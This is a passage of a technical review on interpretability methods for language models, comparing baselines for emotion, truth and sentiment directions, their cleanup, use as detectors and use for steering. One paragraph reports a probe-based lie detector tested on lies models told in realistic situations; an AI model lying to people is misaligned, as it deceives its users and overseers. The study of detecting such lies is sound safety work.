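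Because the stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, the fence appears as often in the average for pride as in the average for all emotions. Subtracting the overall average from the pride average cancels the fence's contribution if the topic adds the same vector for every emotion. The sibling average thus controls for topic, as matched pairs do for an antonym baseline, and one set of stories serves all 171 emotions.

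Smaller versions of the recipe lose some of this balance. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses only nine stories per emotion, so no emotion can cover 100 topics. Each emotion's average is also noisier. By the formula above, its error is about 33% of the typical distance between stories, compared with 3% for 1,200 stories.

#### Removing what varies in neutral text

According to Hollowell, Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence the scores on these vectors, so they added the cleanup step mentioned earlier.

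1. Generate neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. The prompt forbids any feeling, including pleasantries such as "Great question!".
2. Run the model on them and find the directions along which their activations vary most, called principal components.
3. Keep the strongest components until together they account for 50% of the variance.
4. Remove from each emotion vector whatever part of it lies along these components.

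If the components are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the last step is

$$v' = v - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

For example, if the dialogues vary mainly along the first axis, perhaps because some are about code and others about history, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Subtracting the neutral average would shift all 171 emotion vectors by the same amount, whereas the cleanup removes a different amount from each one, depending on how far it lies along the neutral components. Subtracting the average of the texts removes what they have in common, and the cleanup then removes the ways ordinary texts differ. The two steps closely resemble what Mu and Viswanath did to word embeddings in 2018, except that the components now come from separate neutral texts.

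Both operations are linear, so their order makes no difference. The paper that removes the neutral components without subtracting the emotion average therefore gets 171 vectors that all differ from those of the full recipe by the same vector. Like the shared negatives in *AxBench*, this constant changes the cosines between directions but not their differences. It would also affect steering, since it may still contain most of the center. The paper's results about the main axes along which the emotions vary are still comparable with the original study's, because the standard way of finding those axes subtracts the average anyway.

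#### What the cleanup changed

On Gemma, the cleanup removed 18% of the emotion vectors' total squared length. A cleaned vector keeps about 91% of its raw length on average. For this kind of operation, this ratio is also the cosine between the cleaned and raw vectors, so their directions are close but clearly different.

Still, 18% is more than chance would produce. Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues, and if each contributes one average activation, at most 250 components are needed to reach 50% of the variance. Removing them from a random vector in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would reduce its squared length by at most about 5%. Emotion vectors therefore overlap with the ways neutral dialogues differ. The overlap could come from an unwanted property such as formality or from the emotion itself. For example, formal and playful writing differ in tone, so removing formality may also remove some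 of the playfulness.

Hollowell compared the emotion vectors with human ratings to judge whether the cleanup helped. In both models, the vectors vary most along an axis that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and second most along one that runs roughly from calm to agitated ones. Psychologists collected ratings of both qualities in 1977, covering 45 of the 171 emotions.

| Layer | Quality | Correlation, raw vectors | Correlation, cleaned vectors |
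|---|---|---|---|
| 31 of 46 | pleasantness | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| 31 of 46 | agitation | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| input embeddings | pleasantness | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| input embeddings | agitation | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, the cleanup raised both correlations slightly. With only 45 emotions, the 95% interval for the cleaned pleasantness correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so a gain of 0.04 is weak evidence that the cleanup helps. In the input embeddings, where the model has not yet processed the text, the cleanup raised one correlation and lowered the other. The cleanup seems to help slightly at the layer researchers would use, but the improvement isn't certain.

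The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of subtracting the sibling average, because Hollowell subtracted it from both the raw and the cleaned vectors. Neither study compared the sibling average with a neutral or an antonym baseline on the same stories.

The cleaned vectors still often peak on tokens with no emotional meaning. Hollowell scored 47,274 ordinary documents and found the single token on which each vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". The passages around these tokens were often emotional, though. A typical peak fell on the digit in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name, in a phrase about that person's feelings. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the problem partly affects directions in general, and the cleanup did not solve it.

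### What a sibling average deletes

In the additive picture, subtracting a sibling average removes whatever all the siblings share. In the emotion stories, this includes the story format, the presence of a character with feelings, Claude's writing style and emotionality itself. The subtraction therefore helps distinguish pride from relief, but makes it harder to tell whether a text contains any emotion.

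In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) computed emotion directions from word embeddings rather than a language model's activations. For each of 27 emotions, he fitted a regression that predicted from the words of a Reddit comment how many raters had seen that emotion in it. Each resulting direction contrasts one emotion with the whole collection of comments. He then averaged the directions to estimate what they share, which he called "generic emotionality", and removed this average from each of the 27.

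Plisiecki removed each emotion's full component along the average direction, whereas the emotion-vector recipe subtracts the average itself. The results can be quite different, as in this example with invented numbers, where the first entry of each vector is emotionality and the second is pleasantness.

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the sibling average | After removing the average direction |
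|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Contentment | (1, 2) | (-2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Rage | (4, -5) | (1, -5) | (0, -5) |

The sibling average is (3, 0). Subtracting it removes the average level of emotionality but keeps the differences from that average, so joy and rage stay above it and contentment stays below. Removing the average's whole direction deletes those differences too, so joy and contentment end up pointing the same way. Subtraction is therefore better for telling similar emotions apart, and removal is better for getting directions free of emotional intensity.

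Subtracting the average can make neutral text score higher than emotional text. On the contentment direction, a train timetable at (0, 0) scores 0 and a joyful letter at (4, 3) scores -2, so a search of a mixed archive using that direction would rank timetables ahead of joyful letters.

Adding up a text's scores on the sibling directions can't show whether the text is emotional. The directions sum to zero because differences from an average always cancel out, so any text's scores on them also sum to zero, provided the directions haven't been rescaled to equal length. The joyful letter scores 13 for joy, -2 for contentment and -11 for rage, while the timetable scores 0 on all three, so both total 0.

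#### Small sets of siblings

The same cancellation affects the cosines between the directions. For $k$ directions of equal length that add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With 171 emotions, the subtraction by itself produces a cosine of -0.006 between two directions, which hardly matters. With six emotions the cosine is -0.2, and with two it is -1, because each direction is then the reverse of the other. If a researcher compares six emotions and finds a cosine of -0.2 between anger and surprise, the subtraction alone explains it.

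*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a set of this size, following the emotion-vector recipe with six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in models that process both text and images. Only happiness is clearly pleasant, so its direction must contain a lot of general pleasantness, as with the unbalanced lists discussed earlier. Subtracting the average would remove more of that pleasantness if the set also included relief, pride and gratitude.

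Xing and colleagues also found that the arrangement of the six vectors depended more on the source of the examples than on the model. They built the vectors separately from three sets of stories and four sets of images. To compare two versions, they correlated the 15 distances between pairs of emotions. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models with the same source, and 0.66 between different sources in the same model. For example, disgust was closer to happiness in the vectors from one set of face photographs than in those from the other sets.

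They subtracted a separate sibling average for each source, which canceled whatever all six emotions in that source shared. The remaining differences came from how each source portrayed particular emotions, and no common baseline can remove those. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found a similar difference between two sets of stories. The correlation with human ratings of agitation reached 0.45 with stories written by a Gemma model, but no more than 0.21 with stories written by another model, Apertus. The choice of stories had a larger effect here than the cleanup did in Hollowell's comparison.

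#### Lists with many near-synonyms

A sibling average also depends on how many words the list has for each kind of emotion. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, 29 fell under fear and overwhelm, 32 under low mood, and only four under tiredness. The average is therefore closer to fear than to tiredness, so the direction for calm points more strongly away from fear. Weighting each family equally would correct this, but someone would still have to decide what the families are.

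After the average is subtracted, the directions for a family of related concepts still contain what those concepts share. In Gemma, the directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Hollowell collected the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 fear words, 320 in all, and found only 72 distinct peaks among them. He concluded that on ordinary text the whole family behaves like one detector for a racing heart.

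These directions work as they are for telling fear from anger. For telling "afraid" from "nervous", subtracting the average of only the fear family makes more sense. The resulting vectors will be short, because such emotions differ little, and estimating them reliably will take many more stories.

### The default assistant against other characters

A variation on the sibling average leaves out the concept itself. *The Assistant Axis* looks for the direction that separates a chat model's default character from the other characters it can play. The model answers the same questions with and without instructions to play a role. At every layer, the paper subtracts the average activation over all the roles from the average activation over the default answers.

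Here the default answers are the concept and the roles are the baseline. By the identities given earlier, including the default answers in the average would only shorten the vector, so leaving them out hardly affects its direction.

The researchers had first noticed that the main axis of variation among the roles ran roughly from assistant-like ones, such as consultant and analyst, to very different ones. That axis and the subtraction worked equally well in their steering experiments, but they recommend the subtraction for other models. The main axis is whatever the chosen roles differ in most, which in another model might not involve the assistant, while the subtraction involves it by definition.

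They then compared the result with their 240 trait directions in the model Qwen 3 32B. Traits such as "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lay toward the assistant's end of the axis, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" toward the other. These results depend on the list of roles as well as on the assistant. If most of the roles are theatrical, an axis from them to the assistant will run from dramatic to sober, whatever else it captures. Subtracting the average of only the consultant, the analyst and similar roles would give a much shorter vector for how the assistant differs from an ordinary professional.

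The average also includes only answers in which the model fully took on the role. When a model mentions the role but then answers as usual, its activation resembles the default. Including many such answers would move the baseline toward the assistant and shorten the vector, so the same steering coefficient would have a weaker effect. Answers that are only partly in role could also change the vector's direction if the model drops some kinds of role more readily than others.

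## Which baseline reads the concept most accurately

The most accurate baseline depends on which other texts the detector will be used on. For example, a love direction built by contrasting love letters with hate mail may separate those two almost perfectly but still give many bank statements about the same score as a mild love letter.

### A test with three groups

You can find out what a direction detects by using it to score three groups of new texts (texts that show the concept, texts that show the opposite, and neutral texts) and computing the AUROC for each pair of groups.

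- Concept against opposite measures how well the direction tells the two poles apart.
- Concept against neutral measures how well it detects that the concept is present.
- Opposite against neutral reveals what else the direction responds to. A value well below 0.5 means that the opposite scores lower than neutral text, as it should on a scale. A value well above 0.5 means that hate looks more like love than a timetable does, so the direction probably carries something the poles share, such as intensity.

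Take the earlier worked example in its more intense version, with only the axes for valence and intensity. Love is at (3, 4), hate at (-3, 4) and neutral text at (0, 0). Suppose that the texts in each group scatter around their average in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 on each axis. The AUROC for two groups is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

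where $\Delta$ is the gap between their average scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Subtracted from love | Direction | Love vs. hate | Love vs. neutral | Hate vs. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | (6, 0) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| neutral text | (3, 4) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| the average of hate and neutral text | (4.5, 2) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

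The antonym baseline is best at separating love from hate, and the neutral baseline is best at separating love from neutral text. This is expected, because the difference of means between two groups is the best linear detector for telling them apart when texts scatter equally in all directions. Subtracting the average of hate and neutral text works nearly as well on both comparisons, so it is a sensible default for a detector that has to make both.

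The AUROC of about 0.99 for Feature Stories belongs in the love-versus-hate column. Each study discussed here covers only part of the table for real directions built with different baselines.

### What a score of zero means

The baseline used to build a direction doesn't settle where zero falls on it. That depends on a second subtraction, which removes a reference point $r$ from each activation before scoring:

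$$s = \frac{(h - r)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

| Reference point $r$ | Meaning of a score of zero |
|---|---|
| none | nothing in particular, because the center shifts every score |
| midpoint between love and hate | halfway between the poles |
| average of neutral texts | as much love as an average neutral text, or "absent" |
| average of a broad collection | typical for that collection |
| average of all emotions | typical for an emotional text |

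For the antonym direction, it is tempting to skip this step and treat positive scores as love. Without a reference point, however, the score halfway between the poles is

$$\frac{\|\mu_+\|^2 - \|\mu_-\|^2}{2\|v\|}$$

which is zero only if the love average and the hate average happen to have the same length.

The midpoint between love and hate can also differ from the neutral average. If ordinary business letters are a little friendly, with a valence of 1, their average score on the love-minus-hate direction is 1 when measured from the midpoint. A reader who takes zero to mean "no love" would then find love in most of the letters. You can build a direction with one baseline and set its zero with another, and here the neutral average would be the better zero for detecting whether love is present.

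#### Thresholds

Even a meaningful zero is not a good threshold. If zero is the average score of neutral texts, about half of them score above it. In the example, the neutral-baseline direction gives love texts an average score of 5 and neutral texts an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the averages, misses about 11% of the love texts and wrongly flags about 11% of the neutral ones. Raising the threshold to 4.65 cuts the false alarms to 1%, but then the detector catches only 57% of the love texts. The AUROC is 0.96 regardless of the threshold.

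The threshold matters most for rare concepts. If one text in a hundred shows love and the rest are neutral, only about 8% of the texts flagged at a threshold of 2.5 show love, compared with a little over a third at 4.65.

Abdelwahab and colleagues count a concept as present when their classifier for it outputs more than 0.5. This threshold separates presence from absence because their negative texts lack the concept. If the same classifier were trained on love and hate, 0.5 would separate love from hate, and the classifier would assign even a neutral text, such as a timetable, to one of the two.

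Their training data contained equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, so the threshold also assumes the concept is common. They applied the classifiers to stories of 32 sentences in which only the two sentences between paragraphs showed the concept. In their printed example, the ambition score rises above 0.5 where the words imply ambition and falls below it afterward. This is encouraging, but one story isn't enough to estimate how often the threshold fails.

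#### Standardized scores

A common fix is to standardize the scores by subtracting their average over some collection and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of the center and puts directions of different lengths on one scale. But a score of zero then means "typical for this collection". If you standardize scores over a thousand bills and timetables, the highest score will usually be about three standard deviations above the average, even though none of the texts contains any love.

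Computing the average and standard deviation over neutral texts alone avoids most of this problem. A score of 3 then means that very few neutral texts score as high, whatever else is in the archive.

Adding a constant to every score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, leaves their order unchanged, so neither centering nor standardizing affects the AUROC of a single direction. A paper can therefore report an excellent AUROC for a direction even if zero is a useless threshold for detecting the concept. The constant matters when someone compares a text's scores on several directions, because it differs between directions.

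### Discounting noisy directions

The baseline fixes which two averages a detector compares. It doesn't fix how much weight each axis gets. A plain difference of means gives an axis weight in proportion to the gap between the averages, even if texts vary so much on that axis that the gap is of little use. Fisher's rule, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, takes the variation into account:

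$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary within each group and which axes vary together. If the axes vary independently, the rule divides the gap on each axis by that axis's variance.

For example, suppose love and neutral texts differ by 2 on valence and by 2 on a topic axis, because the love texts mention houses more often. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 for valence and 4 for topic. The difference of means is (2, 2) and has an AUROC of 0.75. Fisher's rule gives (2, 0.125), which has an AUROC of 0.93 because it gives topic little weight.

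In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used difference-of-means detectors, with and without the correction, to detect whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement. They applied the correction only when the new texts resembled the ones used to fit the detector, since the variation may be different in other texts. In their experiments, the difference-of-means detectors were about as accurate as logistic regression, which learns the weights directly by predicting each text's label.

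Logistic regression also adjusts for interference from other features, which can make its direction misleading as a picture of the concept. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with hypothetical data in which a second feature varies along a line that is not at right angles to truth. The difference of means points from the false statements to the true ones. Logistic regression's direction no longer does, because it tilts away from the second feature, though it may separate the training texts better.

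Fisher's rule needs a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred texts. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the variance on every axis. As $\lambda$ increases from near zero, the resulting direction moves from the one Fisher's rule gives toward the plain difference of means.

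Better weighting doesn't always help on new texts. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared twelve single directions, including the plain difference of means and several versions of Fisher's rule and logistic regression, and picked the one that worked best across the groups used for fitting. They then measured how much of the difference between the poles in a new group lay along that direction. The chosen direction captured less of the difference than the plain difference of means did in 28 of 60 settings and tied with it in four. This measure favors directions that represent the difference faithfully, so it gives little evidence about detection, where Fisher's rule has its advantage.

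No weighting can make up for a group that is missing from the data. If the texts contain only love and hate, neither Fisher's rule nor logistic regression can learn what separates love from indifference.

### What the neutral cleanup does for detection

The cleanup step in the emotion-vector recipe is a cruder version of Fisher's rule. It deletes the directions along which neutral texts vary most, whereas Fisher's rule shrinks them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much the cleanup step helps in two small Qwen models (0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters).

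They used 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled by emotion, each showing exactly one of eight emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven class averages from its class average. By the identity for sibling averages, this gives 8/7 times the vector from subtracting the average of all eight, so the choice between the two doesn't affect detection. They then ran the cleanup with 12,810 neutral comments. To test the directions, they measured how well each one separated its own emotion from the other seven on 879 new comments.

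| Model | AUROC without cleanup | AUROC with cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.611 | 0.891 |

These are averages over all eight emotions and every layer. Without the cleanup, the directions did only a little better than guessing.

The reason seems to be a single dominant axis. At the two layers the researchers chose for their later experiments, one component accounted for more than 99% of the variance among neutral comments. If an emotion direction lies even slightly along this axis, variation there can outweigh everything else in the score. Under the recipe's 50% rule, the cleanup removed only this component. Fisher's rule would have given the axis a weight close to zero.

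The gain may be much smaller in models without such an axis. On Gemma, Hollowell's correlations with human ratings rose only slightly, although correlations and AUROCs aren't directly comparable.

#### Why the gain disappeared for sentiment

Khan and colleagues also used the directions for a broader task, detecting whether a text is positive or negative. They scored each text on all eight directions and trained a logistic regression on the scores. The cleanup did not improve accuracy on this task.

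| Texts | Model | Accuracy without cleanup | Accuracy with cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| tweets | 0.5B | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| tweets | 3B | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| sentences from film reviews | 0.5B | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| sentences from film reviews | 3B | 79.1% | 78.2% |

A likely explanation is that the regression can combine the eight scores so that the noisy axis cancels. The researchers' measurements of the directions fit this. They subtracted the average of the four unpleasant directions from the average of the four pleasant ones and compared the result with a sentiment direction built from labeled tweets. In the smaller model, the cosine was 0.08 before the cleanup and 0.72 after it. For film reviews, it rose from 0.04 to 0.60. Yet the share of the film-review sentiment direction that some combination of the eight emotion directions could reproduce stayed at about 50%, so the cleanup mainly mattered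 when a single direction was used on its own.

The cleanup should therefore help more when someone scores texts with a single direction than when they feed many scores into a trained classifier.

The test doesn't measure whether the joy direction separates joyful comments from neutral ones, because every test comment showed one of the eight emotions. Khan and colleagues had neutral comments and tweets, but they used the comments for the cleanup and left the tweets out of the sentiment tests. This omission matters for a sibling average, which can rank neutral text above emotional text, as the contentment example showed.

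### Ranking 23 emotions

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors to track the mood of witnesses in real and simulated legal depositions. They used 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and cleaned the vectors with 250 neutral stories. The activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, while a different model wrote the simulated testimony.

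The vectors were tested on 40 new stories per emotion by ranking the 23 emotions for each story. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average, so about 2.9 of the 22 wrong emotions scored higher. The correct emotion therefore outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time.

The paper describes this as an improvement "from the 12/23 chance expectation to 3.9/23 after denoising". The 12 is the average rank that random ordering would give, not the rank before denoising. The comparison therefore shows that the vectors carry information about the emotions they represent, but not how much denoising contributed or whether a neutral or antonym baseline would have ranked the stories better.

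Ranking several emotions for one text also requires their scores to have a comparable zero point. When Vetticaden and colleagues scored the testimony, they took the cosine of each activation with each emotion vector without first subtracting a center from the activation. An emotion whose vector points partly toward that center would then get a higher score in every text. Standardizing each emotion's scores over a common set of texts would remove this advantage.

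### Telling two poles apart on new topics

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict the pole of sentences from groups it hadn't seen. Across three collections, they left out one review site, one type of depression symptom or one political topic at a time. The classifier received either a single direction or the twenty strongest directions of a conceptor fitted to both poles. The single direction was the difference of means, adjusted for noise with the shrunken form of Fisher's rule described above.

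They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two poles, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges below cover the five models at a middle layer.

| Collection | Poles | One direction | Twenty directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| reviews | positive, negative | 87–95% | 88–95% |
| first-person sentences | depression symptom, healthy counterpart | 95–99% | 95–98% |
| tweets | in favor, against | 58–65% | 54–60% |

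One well-weighted direction is usually enough to tell two poles apart. Across the middle and final layers combined, the single direction did better in 25 of 30 settings, tied in two and did worse in three.

The weak results for tweets probably come more from the contrast than from the method. The topics were abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. Being in favor of atheism has little in common with being in favor of Hillary Clinton, so the difference between "in favor" and "against" on four topics is a poor predictor of stance on the fifth. An antonym baseline works on new texts only if the two opposites mean the same thing there.

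The baseline in the depression collection mixes neutral and opposite sentences. Some describe ordinary life ("I move and speak at my normal pace"), while others describe well-being ("I look forward to the future with hope"). We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the classifier separates depression from ordinary life, from well-being, or from both.

This experiment has no neutral group either, so it doesn't compare an antonym baseline with a neutral one. The researchers' Concept Variants sentences cover all three groups, but the paper does not give AUROCs for each pair of groups.

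### Random counterexamples for image models

The choice between random and opposite counterexamples came up earlier in research on image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim and colleagues, popularized the concept activation vector, or CAV. To get a CAV for stripes, you train a linear classifier to separate the activations for images of stripes from those for random images, then take the direction at right angles to its boundary. The researchers then computed the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which moving the activations in that direction raises the class's score.

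Random images, which serve nearly the same purpose as a mean-centered baseline, are useful for testing whether an image has stripes at all. Images of dots would be useful for testing which pattern an image has, but a stripes-versus-dots direction might not be very informative for an image of a plain wall.

Kim and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their own method, which is that any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction. They therefore trained the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and tested whether the resulting shares consistently differed from 0.5. They dropped any concept that failed the test.

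*Explaining Explainability* (2024) used 30 CAVs per concept, each trained on the same concept images but a different random set, and compared their scores with those of CAVs trained on one random set against another. The average score of these random CAVs, often close to 0.5, replaced 0.5 as the point of comparison. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that results can still change from run to run with the random sample, and worked out rules for how many random examples to use.

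The same procedure works for text. You can draw several neutral sets, build a love direction with each, and measure how much the AUROC varies. With a hand-picked opposite, you would have to write several versions of it to measure this variation. The procedure won't reveal a problem that all the draws share, though. If all the neutral texts are recipes, for example, every direction will contain the difference between letters and recipes.

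### Truth and negation

Earlier researchers found that truth classifiers trained on the activations of affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not", even though truth is an either-or concept and so seems ideal for an antonym baseline.

Marks and Tegmark tested Llama 2 models on statements that place cities in countries. True and false statements separated clearly along one line. When they inserted "not" into the same statements, the true and false versions also separated clearly, but at a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model the new line was at roughly right angles to the first. The two lines pointed in opposite directions in early layers and aligned in later layers.

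The contrast between true and false statements may contain a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Similarly, the probability that a larger Llama 2 model gave to the text had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for the city statements and -0.63 for their negations.

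Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for its group of statements, $\tau$ is 1 if the statement is true and -1 if it is false, and $p$ is 1 if it is affirmative and -1 if it is negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ works the same way for both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not".

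Subtracting the false average from the true average gives $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. The dot product of these two vectors is

$$4\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the affirmative direction doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the direction scores true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If $t_G$ is longer, it works on negated statements, though less well than on affirmative ones. This would also explain the pattern Marks and Tegmark found, if $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$ from the early layers to the late ones.

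When both sides of the subtraction have equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels and the difference of means is $2t_G$. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The general direction, $t_G$, separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so it almost always scored false negated statements above true ones.

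The general direction also worked on German statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", which the researchers had not used to fit it. A lie detector based on the two directions reached 94% accuracy, both on factual statements and on lies that the models told in more realistic situations.

Adding negated statements to both sides helped, but switching to a neutral baseline would not have solved the problem. In this formula, a neutral affirmative statement, neither true nor false, would have $\tau = 0$, so subtracting it from true affirmative statements would leave $t_G + t_P$, the same direction as before. A love direction built only from sentences like "She loved the house" could have the same flaw, and including a few sentences like "She never loved the house" in the test texts would expose it.

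## What each baseline does when the direction steers a model

Steering with a difference of means moves activations in the direction from the baseline average to the concept average. A coefficient of 1 moves them the full distance between the two averages, and a coefficient of -1 moves an activation at the concept average back to the baseline average.

### Turning love down and turning hate up

In the worked example, love texts were at (3, 2, 10) on the axes of valence, intensity and format, hate texts at (-3, 2, 10) and neutral sentences at (0, 0, 10). The table shows where three texts end up after one full step along each direction.

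| Starting text and edit | Love − neutral, (3, 2, 0) | Love − hate, (6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loving, subtract the direction | (0, 0, 10), neutral | (-3, 2, 10), hateful |
| Neutral, add the direction | (3, 2, 10), loving | (6, 0, 10), very pleasant but flat |
| Hateful, add the direction | (0, 4, 10), agitated, neither loving nor hateful | (3, 2, 10), loving |

Turning love down is therefore a different aim from turning hate up. Someone who wants a customer service model to gush less wants plain replies, but subtracting the gushing-minus-rude direction can produce rude ones. A smaller coefficient doesn't solve this. Subtracting half of love minus hate from the loving text gives (0, 2, 10), which is as intense as before but has no valence.

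The neutral baseline is the wrong choice for turning hate into love because it leaves the hateful text close to the excited message at (1, 4, 10). Adding half of the love-minus-hate direction to a neutral text gives (3, 0, 10), the mild approval from the worked example.

With a mean-centered baseline, subtracting the love direction moves loving text toward the corpus average, so the choice of corpus determines what "less love" means. With a sibling average over emotions, subtracting the pride direction moves proud text toward the average emotional text, so it stays emotional. The genre and toxicity experiments by Jorgensen and colleagues only added mean-centered directions, so they didn't test the effect of subtracting them.

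A fixed vector also shifts texts that never contained the concept by the same amount. Subtracting the love-minus-neutral vector from a neutral sentence gives (-3, -2, 10), which is unpleasant and has a negative intensity that no ordinary text in the example has. Subtracting a fixed vector is therefore safest when most of the texts contain the concept.

### Vectors of different length

The baseline also affects how far a given coefficient pushes. The four love directions in the worked example had lengths of 6, 3.61, 7 and 3.08, so a coefficient of 1 pushes almost twice as far with love minus hate as with love minus the corpus mean. To compare baselines fairly, you can rescale the vectors so that each gives a push of the same length $D$:

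$$h' = h + D\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D}{\|v\|}$$

For a push of length 3, the coefficients and their effects are as follows.

| Direction | Coefficient | Change in valence, intensity and format |
|---|---|---|
| Love − hate | 0.50 | (3, 0, 0) |
| Love − neutral | 0.83 | (2.50, 1.66, 0) |
| Love − empty prompt | 0.43 | (1.29, 0.86, 2.57) |
| Love − corpus mean | 0.97 | (2.43, 1.46, 0.97) |

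At matched length, the direction built with an empty prompt raises valence less than half as much as love minus hate does, because it mostly changes format. This comparison therefore favors directions that contain little besides valence. It is appropriate if you want to change valence, but less so if you want love with its intensity.

You can also scale the pushes so that each has the same effect on the concept, then compare their other effects. Raising valence by 3 takes a push of 3 with love minus hate, 3.61 with love minus neutral and 7 with love minus the empty prompt. A longer push is more likely to make the text incoherent.

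Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that researchers usually choose the steering coefficient by grid search, which means sampling hundreds of steered responses per vector, and that the best value varies from vector to vector. A comparison that uses the same coefficients for every baseline, without rescaling, can therefore test one vector near its best strength and another far beyond it. Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training the coefficient together with the direction.

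### One vector and two kinds of prompt

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the effect of an antonym vector on positive and negative prompts separately, and compared it with a conceptor. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to a set of activations. It keeps the directions along which those activations vary most and shrinks the others. Steering with a vector adds the same vector to every activation, whereas a conceptor rescales what each activation already contains. A conceptor fitted to both poles can therefore strengthen either one, depending on which pole the text already shows.

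The experiment used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Classifiers scored the model's answers with and without steering. The win ratio is the share of prompts on which steering made the answer more positive if the prompt was positive, or more negative if the prompt was negative.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add positive − negative | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
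| Add negative − positive | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Conceptor fitted to both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Whether 0.16 is a failure depends on the aim. The researchers wanted to strengthen sentiment of either kind, so for them the antonym vector did badly. If the aim is to make negative answers more positive, a working vector should produce a low ratio on negative prompts. The paper's smaller test set has 25 prompts per pole. If the table comes from that set, one prompt changes a ratio by 0.04, so small differences mean little.

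To strengthen both poles with a vector, the researchers subtracted the average over random sentences from the average over both poles. In the worked example, this gives (0, 2, 0), the step from neutral text to the midpoint between love and hate, which is pure intensity. One might expect this vector to make happy answers happier and angry answers angrier.

The vector had only a slight effect. On 500 new prompts, its win ratio for sentiment was 0.56 in both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the conceptor. For political leaning it was 0.50 and 0.48, and for depression 0.50 and 0.55. So steering with what the two poles share may not control the intensity of feeling. But the random sentences also differed from the concept sentences in topic, so the vector probably contained more than intensity.

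The conceptor has drawbacks too. When the researchers blended its output with the original activation, 13% of settings gave overlong, usually incoherent answers. When they replaced the activation entirely, 38% did, compared with 30% for the researchers' vector.

A two-sided method strengthens whatever is already there, so it can make a model more one-sided if the model starts with a preference. In a multiple-choice test on political questions, the 2-billion-parameter model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time without steering and 84% of the time with the conceptor. Neutral answers fell from 8% to 0%, which leaves about 16% for the right-leaning option, down from 22%.

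### Equal pushes from antonym and neutral baselines

In *The Geometry Of Conceptors*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared antonym and neutral baselines in five models, using pushes of matched length. The average shift toward the positive pole was 0.294 with the antonym baseline and 0.055 with a neutral one. In the main setting, the pushes were 1.7% to 7.5% as long as a typical activation.

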